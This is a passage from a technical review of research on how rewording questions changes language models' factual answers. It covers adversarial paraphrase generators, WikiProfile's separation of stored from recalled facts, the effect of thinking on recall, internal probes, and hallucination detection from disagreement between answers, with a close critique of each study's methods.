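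The scoring partly guards against rewordings that change a question's meaning. GPT-4.1 had the reworded question when it assessed the reply, so a correct answer to that question shouldn't have counted as a hallucination. But if none of the four options answers the reworded question, any option the model picks is wrong.

### A model trained to write difficult paraphrases

SECA runs a new search for every question and model. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model to write difficult paraphrases directly, partly to produce training data that would make other models more consistent. They made two versions, from Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

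The generator is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several paraphrases of a question, each receives a reward, and training makes paraphrases like the best-rewarded ones more likely. In the first stage, a paraphrase gets one point if DeepSeek-V3 judges it equivalent to the original, plus up to one more for differing from the others in its group. If it changes the meaning, it gets no points at all.

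In the second stage, Qwen 2.5 3B answers each paraphrase and DeepSeek-V3 grades the answer from 0 for correct to 2 for wrong. The grade is added to the reward, but a paraphrase that Qwen still answers correctly gets no reward. Training used about 7,000 questions that Qwen had answered correctly in their original wording, taken from SimpleQuestions, a set of questions about single facts.

The prompt also asks the generator for "confusing stylistic patterns" and suggests double negatives, nested clauses and archaic words. The resulting paraphrases may keep the meaning, but many are harder to read than what an ordinary user would type.

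Yu and colleagues report two error rates. Both include only questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording.

- The single-paraphrase error rate is the share of these questions for which one paraphrase is equivalent to the original and gets a wrong answer.
- The worst-of-five error rate is the share for which at least one of five paraphrases is equivalent and gets a wrong answer.

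A paraphrase that DeepSeek-V3 judges non-equivalent counts as a non-failure, so it can't raise either rate. These are the results on SimpleQuestions with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The last column is the worst-of-five rate expected if a model failed independently on each paraphrase.

| Model | Correct in original wording | Single-paraphrase error rate | Worst-of-five error rate | Worst of five if independent |
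| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 21.3% | 30.4% | 71.4% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 23.7% | 56.8% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 32.9% | 46.4% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.0% | 24.1% | 37.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.8% | 25.3% | 40% |

The larger generator raised Llama's worst-of-five rate to 71.1% but barely changed GPT-5's, which was 26.0%. With the smaller generator, GPT-5 did better on two other sets of questions, where its worst-of-five rates were 13.3% (PopQA) and 11.9% (TruthfulQA).

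These rates count answers that change from right to wrong but not those that change from wrong to right, so they do not measure the change in overall accuracy. When Faghih and colleagues paraphrased SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1 lost a similar share of its correct answers, about 11%, but gained enough new ones to make up for the loss. GPT-5's overall accuracy could also have changed little or not at all, despite its 9.8% rate.

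Training the generator seems to have improved its accuracy as a paraphraser more than its ability to cause errors. Yu and colleagues had several models paraphrase the TruthfulQA questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly. Dividing the single-paraphrase error rate by the share of paraphrases judged equivalent gives a rough error rate for equivalent paraphrases alone:

| Writer of the paraphrases | Judged equivalent | Single-paraphrase error rate | Errors per equivalent paraphrase |
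| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | 47% |
| The same model after the first stage | 80.4% | 38.7% | 48% |
| The same model after both stages | 87.5% | 45.5% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, untrained | 93.2% | 41.8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 97.7% | 50.8% | 52% |

The last column varies little, though it is approximate because the share judged equivalent covers all TruthfulQA questions, not just those that Qwen 2.5 7B answered correctly. DeepSeek-V3 received the same prompt without special training, and its paraphrases caused as many errors as the fully trained generator's. The prompt's request for confusing language may therefore matter more than the training.

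### Why failures fall on the same questions

GPT-5 failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 25.3% of questions. If each paraphrase had an independent 9.8% chance of failure, that figure would be about 40% (1 − 0.902⁵), so the failures must cluster on certain questions. If the first paraphrase is typical of the five, GPT-5 failed on an average of about 0.49 paraphrases per question (5 × 0.098). Questions with any failure would then average about 1.9 failures out of five (0.49 / 0.253), compared with about 1.2 if failures were independent.

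The clustering is stronger for DeepSeek-V3. When it failed on any of a question's five paraphrases, it failed on about 3.6 of them on average. For such questions, the original wording looks like a lucky exception among wordings that the model mostly gets wrong.

Clustering alone doesn't show that GPT-5 has stable knowledge of some facts and wording-dependent knowledge of others. Selecting questions that a model first answered correctly also includes lucky guesses. Suppose GPT-5 always answers 39% of the questions correctly and another 37% incorrectly. On the remaining 24%, each rewording gives it an independent two-thirds chance of answering correctly.

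In this example, GPT-5 gets 39% + 16% = 55% right in the original wording. The uncertain questions make up 16/55, or 29%, of those correct answers. GPT-5 fails each new paraphrase of an uncertain question a third of the time, so its single-paraphrase error rate is 29% × 1/3, or about 9.7%. The worst-of-five rate is 29% × (1 − (2/3)⁵), or about 25%. Both match the measured rates, although no wording in the example is harder than any other.

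The real distribution is surely less tidy, but the match shows that we can't tell from these rates whether the wordings are difficult or the model's knowledge is unreliable. A direct test would include questions the model first got wrong. If the original wording had no special advantage, gains on those questions should roughly balance losses on the questions it first got right.

Some clusters may come from the questions themselves. In *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks*, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2015) created SimpleQuestions by showing people a single fact from the Freebase database and asking them to turn it into a question. They left out facts whose subject and relation had more than ten possible answers, but a question can still have up to ten correct ones in the database. If the answer key lists only the answer from the original fact, a model that gives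 that answer to the original question and another correct answer to a paraphrase would be marked wrong on the paraphrase.

Petrochuk and Zettlemoyer (2018), in *SimpleQuestions Nearly Solved*, found that 33.9% of the 10,845 questions they checked had more than one valid reading. "Who wrote Gulliver's Travels?" could refer to the book, a television series or either of two films, and the dataset links it to the television series. Different readings can share an answer, and Jonathan Swift is a reasonable answer for several of these. But another of their examples, "Name a character from Gulliver's Travels", has many answers. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of GPT-5's failures were on such questions.

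Exact-match scoring may add more failures by marking correct answers wrong. Yu and colleagues used it on PopQA, where DeepSeek-R1's single-paraphrase error rate was 43.8%, nearly twice Llama 3.1 8B's 23.0%. DeepSeek-R1 is a much stronger model, so its knowledge is unlikely to be that unstable. Awkward paraphrases may have led it to word correct answers differently. Some failures are non-answers, as in one printed example where the model answers "Spanish" to the original question and "unknown" to the paraphrase.

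### Decoding and human checks

Yu and colleagues turned off random sampling when models answered questions, while the generator wrote its paraphrases at a temperature of 0.7. They conclude that any change in an answer must come from the paraphrase. This is mostly reasonable for the small open models but less clear for GPT-5, which they could reach only through OpenAI's interface and whose settings they don't describe.

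Faghih and colleagues found that, even without sampling, repeating a question changed the verdict for up to 4.9% of questions. That is about a fifth of Llama's 23.7% single-paraphrase error rate, but half of GPT-5's 9.8%. To account for this, Yu and colleagues could have asked each original question five more times and subtracted those failures. Liang and colleagues asked each of their original questions thirty times.

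Yu and colleagues checked their equivalence judge, DeepSeek-V3, against people. At least three graduate students reviewed each of 500 paraphrases of 100 TruthfulQA questions, without seeing any answers. By majority vote, the students accepted 83% of these paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% across the whole dataset. But the paper gives only these totals, so the students and the model may have accepted different paraphrases.

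If DeepSeek-V3 also accepted 87.5% of this sample, people accepted between 81% and 95% of the paraphrases that it passed. The upper figure applies if it passed every paraphrase that people accepted (83/87.5). The lower figure applies if the two sets overlapped as little as possible, with both people and the model accepting 83 + 87.5 − 100 = 70.5 paraphrases in every hundred (70.5/87.5). Either rate would be better than that of SECA's checker, though the two evaluations used different questions and standards.

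Even the better figure implies that 4.5% of paraphrases were faulty but passed the judge. GPT-5 failed on only 6.2% of TruthfulQA questions with this generator, so faulty paraphrases could account for most of its failures. They could also account for few of them, since the difference between 83% and 87.5% is close to the sampling error. They can't explain most of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B, which failed on 55% of the TruthfulQA questions it had first answered correctly.

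Reviewing only the paraphrases that caused failures would be more useful, since those determine the error rate. Reviewers would also need to see the answer key to catch questions with several right answers.

### When the prompt contains the answer

Sharma and colleagues applied similar searches to models that were given a source text along with the question. Their results show that rewording can affect how a model uses information it is given. They are not evidence about stored knowledge, because the models did not need to recall a fact.

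An adapted version of SECA turned 70% of GPT-5 mini's faithful answers into unfaithful ones on FaithEval, and about 25% on two other datasets. The equivalence judge was again imperfect. In a mixed sample, two people confirmed 82% and 89% of the pairs it had passed. In about 23% of the successful attacks on closed models, the model declined to answer or hedged, so those failures weren't necessarily false statements.

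In FaithEval, an answer can also be unfaithful to the source text but factually correct, because the source texts are deliberately false. One text describes a facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. After a rewording, a model called the disease a transmissible cancer, which contradicts the text but is true.

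## Whether the fact is stored but not reached

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have learned the fact, or it may have learned it but failed to produce it for that question. Rewording the question seldom shows which of these happened. Some researchers have looked for stored facts more directly, by showing a model the kind of text it probably learned them from or by examining its internal calculations.

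### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) introduced WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The title refers to the difference between facts that a model never stored (empty shelves) and facts that it stored but can't retrieve (lost keys).

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Each fact has ten questions:

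- Two questions test storage. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia passage from just before the answer. In the other, it gets the same passage followed by a question.
- Two direct questions, in different phrasings, ask for whatever comes second in the passage (here the bassist), without showing the passage.
- Two reverse questions, also in different phrasings, ask for whatever comes first (here the band).
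- Four multiple-choice questions repeat the direct and reverse questions with four options each.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions. It also searched the web for other answers, and the researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions had more than one possible answer. They then reviewed 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. They found 3 errors in a further sample of 50 facts that three of the four models had got wrong, so faulty questions probably cause a few of the apparent memory failures.

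Thirteen models from Google and OpenAI answered each question eight times at a temperature of 1, both with and without thinking, which produced about 4.5 million answers. An LLM judge marked them, and each question received a grade:

grade = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model counts as encoding a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It counts as knowing the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. Thinking was always turned off for the storage questions, to make it harder for a model to work out an answer it had not stored.

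These definitions sort facts into five profiles. Take the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester:

- *Encoding failure:* the model can't complete a passage about the gig, and it can't answer all four questions either.
- *Recall failure:* it completes the passage with "the Boardwalk" but fails at least one of the four questions, even with thinking.
- *Direct recall:* it completes the passage and answers all four questions without thinking.
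- *Recall with thinking:* it completes the passage but needs thinking to answer all four questions.
- *Inference without encoding:* it can't complete the passage but answers the questions with thinking, perhaps by combining what it knows about Oasis and about Manchester's clubs.

This is how the facts divided for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Inference without encoding |
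| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all facts despite having encoded them, and they still failed on 11% to 12% with thinking. These encoding rates apply only to facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data. The models may well not have encoded more obscure facts.

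### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six, 1 − 0.2² = 96% of facts would count as encoded and only 0.8⁴ = 41% as known, even though the tests were equally hard. Results on the same fact are surely correlated, which makes this built-in gap smaller, but some of the measured gap must come from comparing an easy standard with a strict one. A fairer test would compare results on the same question with and without the passage before it, since little else would differ.

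The passages may also help a model guess the answer. They average 116 words, and the one for Love and Money names the city, the year and three other members of the band. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that should be hard to guess, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so the passages don't help a weak model much. A stronger model could still make better guesses from the same clues.

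In the Gemma 3 family, retrieval improved a great deal with model size. The 1B model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, while the 27B model recalled 47%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more without necessarily retrieving it better, because recall failures rose from 13% of all facts in the 1B model to 32% in the 27B model. But the larger model had encoded far more facts that it could fail to recall.

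### Rare facts and reverse questions

Questions about rare facts were one of the two kinds that caused most of the trouble. Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by how often people visited the Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. The gap in recall was much larger: it directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the rare ones. These figures fit poorly with a lack of storage capacity, which earlier researchers often gave as the reason for such failures.

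The other kind was reverse questions. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which band first played at the Boardwalk. Berglund and colleagues had named this the reversal curse. GPT-5 answered both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. It answered all four for about 65%, and for roughly half of the rest it failed only on reverse questions.

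It is less clear that these are failures to retrieve a stored fact. Both storage questions have the same answer as the direct questions, so a model can pass them without having stored any link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis. Calderon and colleagues reply that models recognise the answers to reverse questions. In the multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four.

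However, recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and the options can contain clues. The reverse question about Love and Money mentions former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is "Friends Again", so a model can rule that out without knowing anything about the band. The multiple-choice results show that models have some usable information in the reverse direction, but perhaps not enough to name the answer without options.

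### What the null result on phrasing covers

Calderon and colleagues also compared formal and natural phrasings of four kinds of question (direct, reverse, and the multiple-choice version of each) for 13 models, each with and without thinking. None of the 104 tests showed a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests.

The rewordings were mild. The formal reverse question about Love and Money includes the phrase "the name of the band that was formed by bassist Bobby Paterson", and the natural one is "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" Both keep every name, so this result doesn't cover rewrites like ObfusQA's.

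The tests could also miss small effects. With the correction they used, a difference that appears in only one test counts as significant only if the probability of it arising by chance is less than about 1 in 10,000. With 2,150 facts and a success rate near 80%, the difference must be roughly 5 points if the test treats the two phrasings as separate samples, or about 3 points if it compares them fact by fact and a tenth of the verdicts change. The tests would probably have missed a loss as small as GPT-4o's 2.4 points on paraphrased SimpleQA questions.

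The tests also don't show whether individual answers changed. They compare only the distributions of successes, in which gains and losses can cancel out, as they largely did in the experiments with ordinary paraphrases. WikiProfile therefore doesn't contradict those experiments. Counting the facts that passed in one phrasing and failed in the other would show how unstable these models' answers were.

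In their discussion, Calderon and colleagues describe recall as sensitive to "surface-level query characteristics", but their results support a narrower claim. Reversing a question changes which fact the model has to produce, and rarity is a property of the fact, so neither is a surface feature. The one surface feature they varied had no measurable effect on the averages.

### Why thinking helps a model remember

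Thinking often helped models answer questions that don't require several steps of reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. Among models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without thinking, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

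Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. Thinking makes answers more varied, which improves the chance that at least one of eight is right.
2. Thinking lets the model infer the answer from other facts.
3. Thinking helps the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

Most models trained to think became more consistent as well as more often right, and more variety can't explain the gain in consistency. Inference is harder to rule out. It should work even for facts that the model hasn't encoded, and it seldom did, but a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues favour retrieval as the simplest explanation.

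The Gemma 3 models, which can think only when prompted to, behaved differently. They gave at least one correct answer to more questions but consistently correct answers to fewer.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how the extra text helps. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3 32B on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates. Each model answered each question 100 times with thinking and 100 times without. The researchers then estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. This measure resembles any-wording accuracy, except that the wording stays the same.

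The advantage of thinking often grew as the number of sampled answers, k, increased, and for Qwen 3 on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of k. This suggests that thinking does more than raise the probability of answers the model was already likely to give. If that were all it did, the advantage should shrink as k grows, because a model without thinking would eventually produce the same answers. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were only about a hundred complex questions.

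Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length mattered, but accuracy on SimpleQA Verified fell again when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

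The content of the thinking also helped. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest as context with thinking turned off. This worked better than filler of the same length. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly but could after being given the first nine. The list may have helped as much because it was a familiar sequence to complete as because it contained related facts. This example resembles WikiProfile's storage test, in which the model also does better when given a passage like the ones it learned from.

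Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to these related facts. That may be true for pass@k, but it is less clear for single attempts. With ordinary thinking, average accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, so meaningless filler produced more than three quarters of the improvement.

The facts that a model recalls while thinking can also be false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every fact in the thinking was true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. They plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate with only true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would mean that false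 facts had no effect. But some of these rates come from as few as ten answers, and random error in the rate on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so the slope could fall below 1 even if false facts did no harm.

According to Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, models trained to reason don't do their best reasoning by default when recalling facts for trivia questions. The researchers tested four such models on TriviaQA, the main source of ObfusQA's questions, and on Natural Questions, with and without a request to think step by step.

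### Knowledge that shows only inside a model

A model may contain information about a fact even if none of its answers state it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such information in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times. If none of a model's answers to a question was correct, the researchers added the correct one to those answers.

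They then measured how well different scores separated right answers from wrong ones:

K = (pairs with the right answer ranked above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

Some scores were external, such as the probability that the model would write an answer or label it as true. The internal score came from a probe, a simple classifier trained on other questions to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

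One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 usually answered "BMW":

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
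| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. The model's own probabilities rank three of them correctly, so K is 3/8, while the probe ranks all eight correctly. Across the three models, the probe's average K was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external score's, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never gave a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

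This is some of the strongest evidence that a model can hold a fact it practically never produces. However, the probe may partly respond to how plausible an answer looks, and a correct name taken from a database might look more plausible than unlikely answers drawn at random from the model. The practical gain was also small. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when the list always included the correct answer.

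The study also used only one wording of each question, although its definition of knowledge covers all paraphrases. Another wording might have brought out some of the hidden answers. Calderon and colleagues similarly argue that knowledge that seems available only inside a model may surface in the right context.

A model's internal signals can also depend on wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of probe that separate true statements from false ones. Across several model families and datasets, the probes became less accurate after superficial changes to the statements' presentation. Haller and colleagues conclude that a model's unstable answers may reflect unstable knowledge, rather than solid knowledge that is hard to reach. A probe's success with one wording therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact independently of wording.

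### ObfusQA's three internal measurements

Ghosh and colleagues also examined the internals of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to see how disguising a question affects them. They interpreted all three of their measurements as signs that disguised questions disrupt memory or reasoning, but none of the measurements distinguishes a failure to recall the fact from a failure to understand the question.

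The first was confidence, measured as the probability that a model assigns to the phrase "I know". It was 28% to 32% lower on NEI rewrites than on base questions, 42% to 46% lower on DI rewrites and up to 51% lower on CO rewrites. Confidence should fall whether the model has lost access to the answer or can't interpret the question, so the drop doesn't show which happened. Confidence also doesn't track accuracy closely. It was lowest on CO rewrites, but the seven models in the main experiment scored slightly higher on those than on DI rewrites.

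For the second measurement, Ghosh and colleagues tried to detect whether the questions had appeared in the models' training data, a task called membership inference. Their method, Min-K%++, scores a text by the tokens the model finds least likely, on the theory that a text from the training data contains few very unlikely tokens. Such tests are usually summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. The AUROC is 100% for a perfect test and 50% for random guessing.

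For Llama, the AUROC was 47% to 55% on base questions, 43% to 45% on NEI rewrites and 38% to 44% on DI and CO rewrites. Mistral's results were similar. The base questions are already at chance level, so the test found no sign that the models had memorised them. Lower scores on the rewrites therefore can't show that memorisation was lost, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that rewriting disrupts recall and makes the questions new to the models. An AUROC of 40% means only that the rewrites usually looked less familiar than the comparison texts.

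No test was needed to show that the rewrites were new to both models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote them, came out after Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The measurement is also unreliable for such short texts. The least likely 20% of an average base question is about two tokens, compared with 23 for an average CO rewrite.

Even a good membership test can only suggest that a model was trained on a particular string of words, which doesn't settle whether the model has stored the fact. A model can learn who invented the telephone from thousands of pages that never contain the trivia question. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that such tests are hard partly because a paraphrased training text can keep the information of the original without matching its wording. The trace of any single text is also faint, because a model is trained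 on so many others.

The third measurement was the norm of the models' internal activity at each layer. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Ghosh and colleagues averaged the norm over all tokens in a question and found that it dropped sharply around layer 14 for base questions and around layer 12 for rewrites. They interpret the earlier drop as the model compressing the meaning too soon, before it has resolved the references.

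Length is a simpler possible explanation. In an average over 12 tokens, each token has about ten times as much weight as in an average over 116, so one token with an unusually large norm could dominate the result for a base question and hardly affect a CO rewrite. Long but plain questions would have been a useful control. So would comparing rewrites the models answered correctly with ones they got wrong, because an early drop in both would suggest that the drop doesn't cause the errors.

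### Following an answer through the layers

Yu and colleagues made a closer comparison, because their paraphrases were supposed to keep the meaning and each example started with a correct answer. They used the logit lens to estimate which word Qwen 2.5 3B favoured at each layer:

preference = log p(first token of the right answer) − log p(first token of the wrong answer)

In one example, the right answer was "Greek". With the original question, the model's preference for "Greek" grew in the later layers. With one paraphrase, its preference shifted towards "film", and with another, towards "English". The original and paraphrased questions produced similar preferences in the early and middle layers, then diverged. If this pattern is typical, the model can still process a question at first when a damaging paraphrase is used, but the paraphrase changes which answer the model prefers near the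 end.

Yu and colleagues give only a handful of such examples and caution that these don't prove what causes the errors. They also chose cases in which the final answer changed, so the last layer had to favour the wrong token and a divergence somewhere was inevitable. Only its late position is informative, and even that is uncertain, because early layers may contain information about the answer that the logit lens can't yet turn into words. In another example the wrong answer was "unknown", so the model was moving towards declining to answer rather than towards a rival fact.

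Yu and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of whole question-and-answer pairs. The representations of the original and paraphrased pairs were further apart when the paraphrase led to a wrong answer than when the answer stayed correct, which the researchers describe as a drift in the response. But the text they compared included the answer, so a different answer would itself change the representation.

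Their comparison of harmful and harmless paraphrases is more useful. The two groups had similar lengths and similarly complex grammar, so these alone don't explain why some paraphrases fail. To test whether the model could still reach the right answer, the researchers could copy its internal activity from the original question into the paraphrased one, layer by layer, and see at which layer the correct answer returned.

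## Using disagreement between wordings to detect false answers

The experiments described so far needed an answer key to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question has no answer key, but disagreement between answers can partly replace it. A program sends the model the question in several wordings, groups the answers that mean the same, and flags the answer as doubtful if the groups disagree.

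Suppose a model gets the telephone question in five wordings and gives these answers:

- "Alexander Graham Bell"
- "Bell"
- "It was Alexander Graham Bell."
- "Thomas Edison"
- "Elisha Gray"

The first three mean the same, so there are three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The usual measure of their spread is the entropy, where p is the share of each group:

H = −(sum of p × ln p) = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95

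Entropy is zero if all five answers fall into one group and ln 5, or about 1.61, if each falls into its own group. The five answers above are all different strings, so without grouping their entropy would be 1.61, and differences in phrasing would look like doubt about the inventor.

The method detects disagreement, so it misses a false answer that the model gives for every wording. Five answers of "Edison" have the same entropy, zero, as five answers of "Bell".

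Detecting false answers through disagreement also requires strict paraphrases. When ObfusQA's rewrites served as the alternative wordings, each of the four models asked about *Gentlemen Prefer Blondes* named Anita Loos twice and gave two different wrong names. These answers have an entropy of 1.04 nats, so a detector would probably flag the correct answer to the base question as false.

### Repeating a question or rewording it

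The best-known version of this measure is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sampled ten answers to each question without rewording it, and grouped two answers together if each entailed the other in the context of the question. In one example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

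The main version of semantic entropy weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group, as in the telephone example, and worked about as well. Across six open models and five datasets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC (the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one) of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping. Some mistakes came from the grouping. In one example, the program put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and treated a correct answer as doubtful.

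Repeating a question in the same words can't expose an error that depends on the wording. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Is 3691 a prime number?" The model answered no three times, inventing factors such as 7 and 13, but correctly answered yes to "Is the number 3691 prime?"

SAC3 uses a language model to write ten rewordings of a question and check that they are equivalent to the original. The score is the share of rewordings whose answers disagree with the original answer. SAC3 compares question-answer pairs, because "yes" to one wording can mean the same as "no" to another.

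With GPT-3.5, ten rewordings of a question detected false answers better than ten repeats of the same wording, raising the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions. GPT-4 gained about as much. Most of the benefit came from the first five rewordings. On questions about prime numbers, rewording raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.99. That result is less informative because every number in the test was prime and the researchers had written the false answers themselves, so a model that called every number prime would have earned a perfect score.

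Rewording helped less in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sampled eight answers to each of three paraphrases and calculated the entropy of the pooled answers. On 500 TriviaQA questions, the AUROC rose from 0.828 to 0.840 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.817 to 0.829 for Qwen 3 14B. It fell for both models on SQuAD questions given without their reading passages. A better method of grouping the answers usually helped more than paraphrasing, although the two together raised Qwen's AUROC on TriviaQA to 0.887.

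The results may differ partly because SAC3 compares the original answer with the answers to the paraphrases, while the entropy method compares only the answers to the paraphrases with each other. If a model answers "Edison" to the original question and "Bell" to every paraphrase, SAC3 gives the original answer the worst possible score. The entropy is zero, which does not indicate a possible error.

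Results also vary widely by dataset. In *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), the AUROC of semantic entropy on Qwen and Gemma models ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. In one set of results, entropy without grouping answers by meaning did better than semantic entropy for all seven models.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The share of the largest group can also be used to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* on commercial models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral families.

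Wang and colleagues corrected an error that arises from using the same answers to find the most common one and to measure its share. If a model is equally likely to give either of two names, each has a true share of 50%. In ten answers, however, the more common name will have an average share of about 62%, because the split is usually uneven by chance. They therefore found the most common answer in one batch and measured its share in another. On three sets of open-ended questions, this gave better-calibrated estimates than the models' stated confidence for most combinations of model and dataset.

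The researchers repeated each question in the same wording, so these estimates would miss errors tied to that wording.

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeats every time. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same thing. As Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models increased in size, inconsistent errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. If this trend continues, checking for disagreement will catch a smaller share of errors as models get stronger.

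On four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. The second result follows almost directly from the definition of self-consistent errors, because their entropy is about zero and no correct answer can have an entropy below zero.

Asking a different model is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a second model's internal activity as it processed the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with a similar one for the first model improved detection of self-consistent errors in every comparison. On TriviaQA, for example, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.792 to 0.847.

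These tests, too, repeated questions without rewording them. Some self-consistent errors would presumably disappear in another wording, as the one about 3691 did.

### Prompt multiplicity

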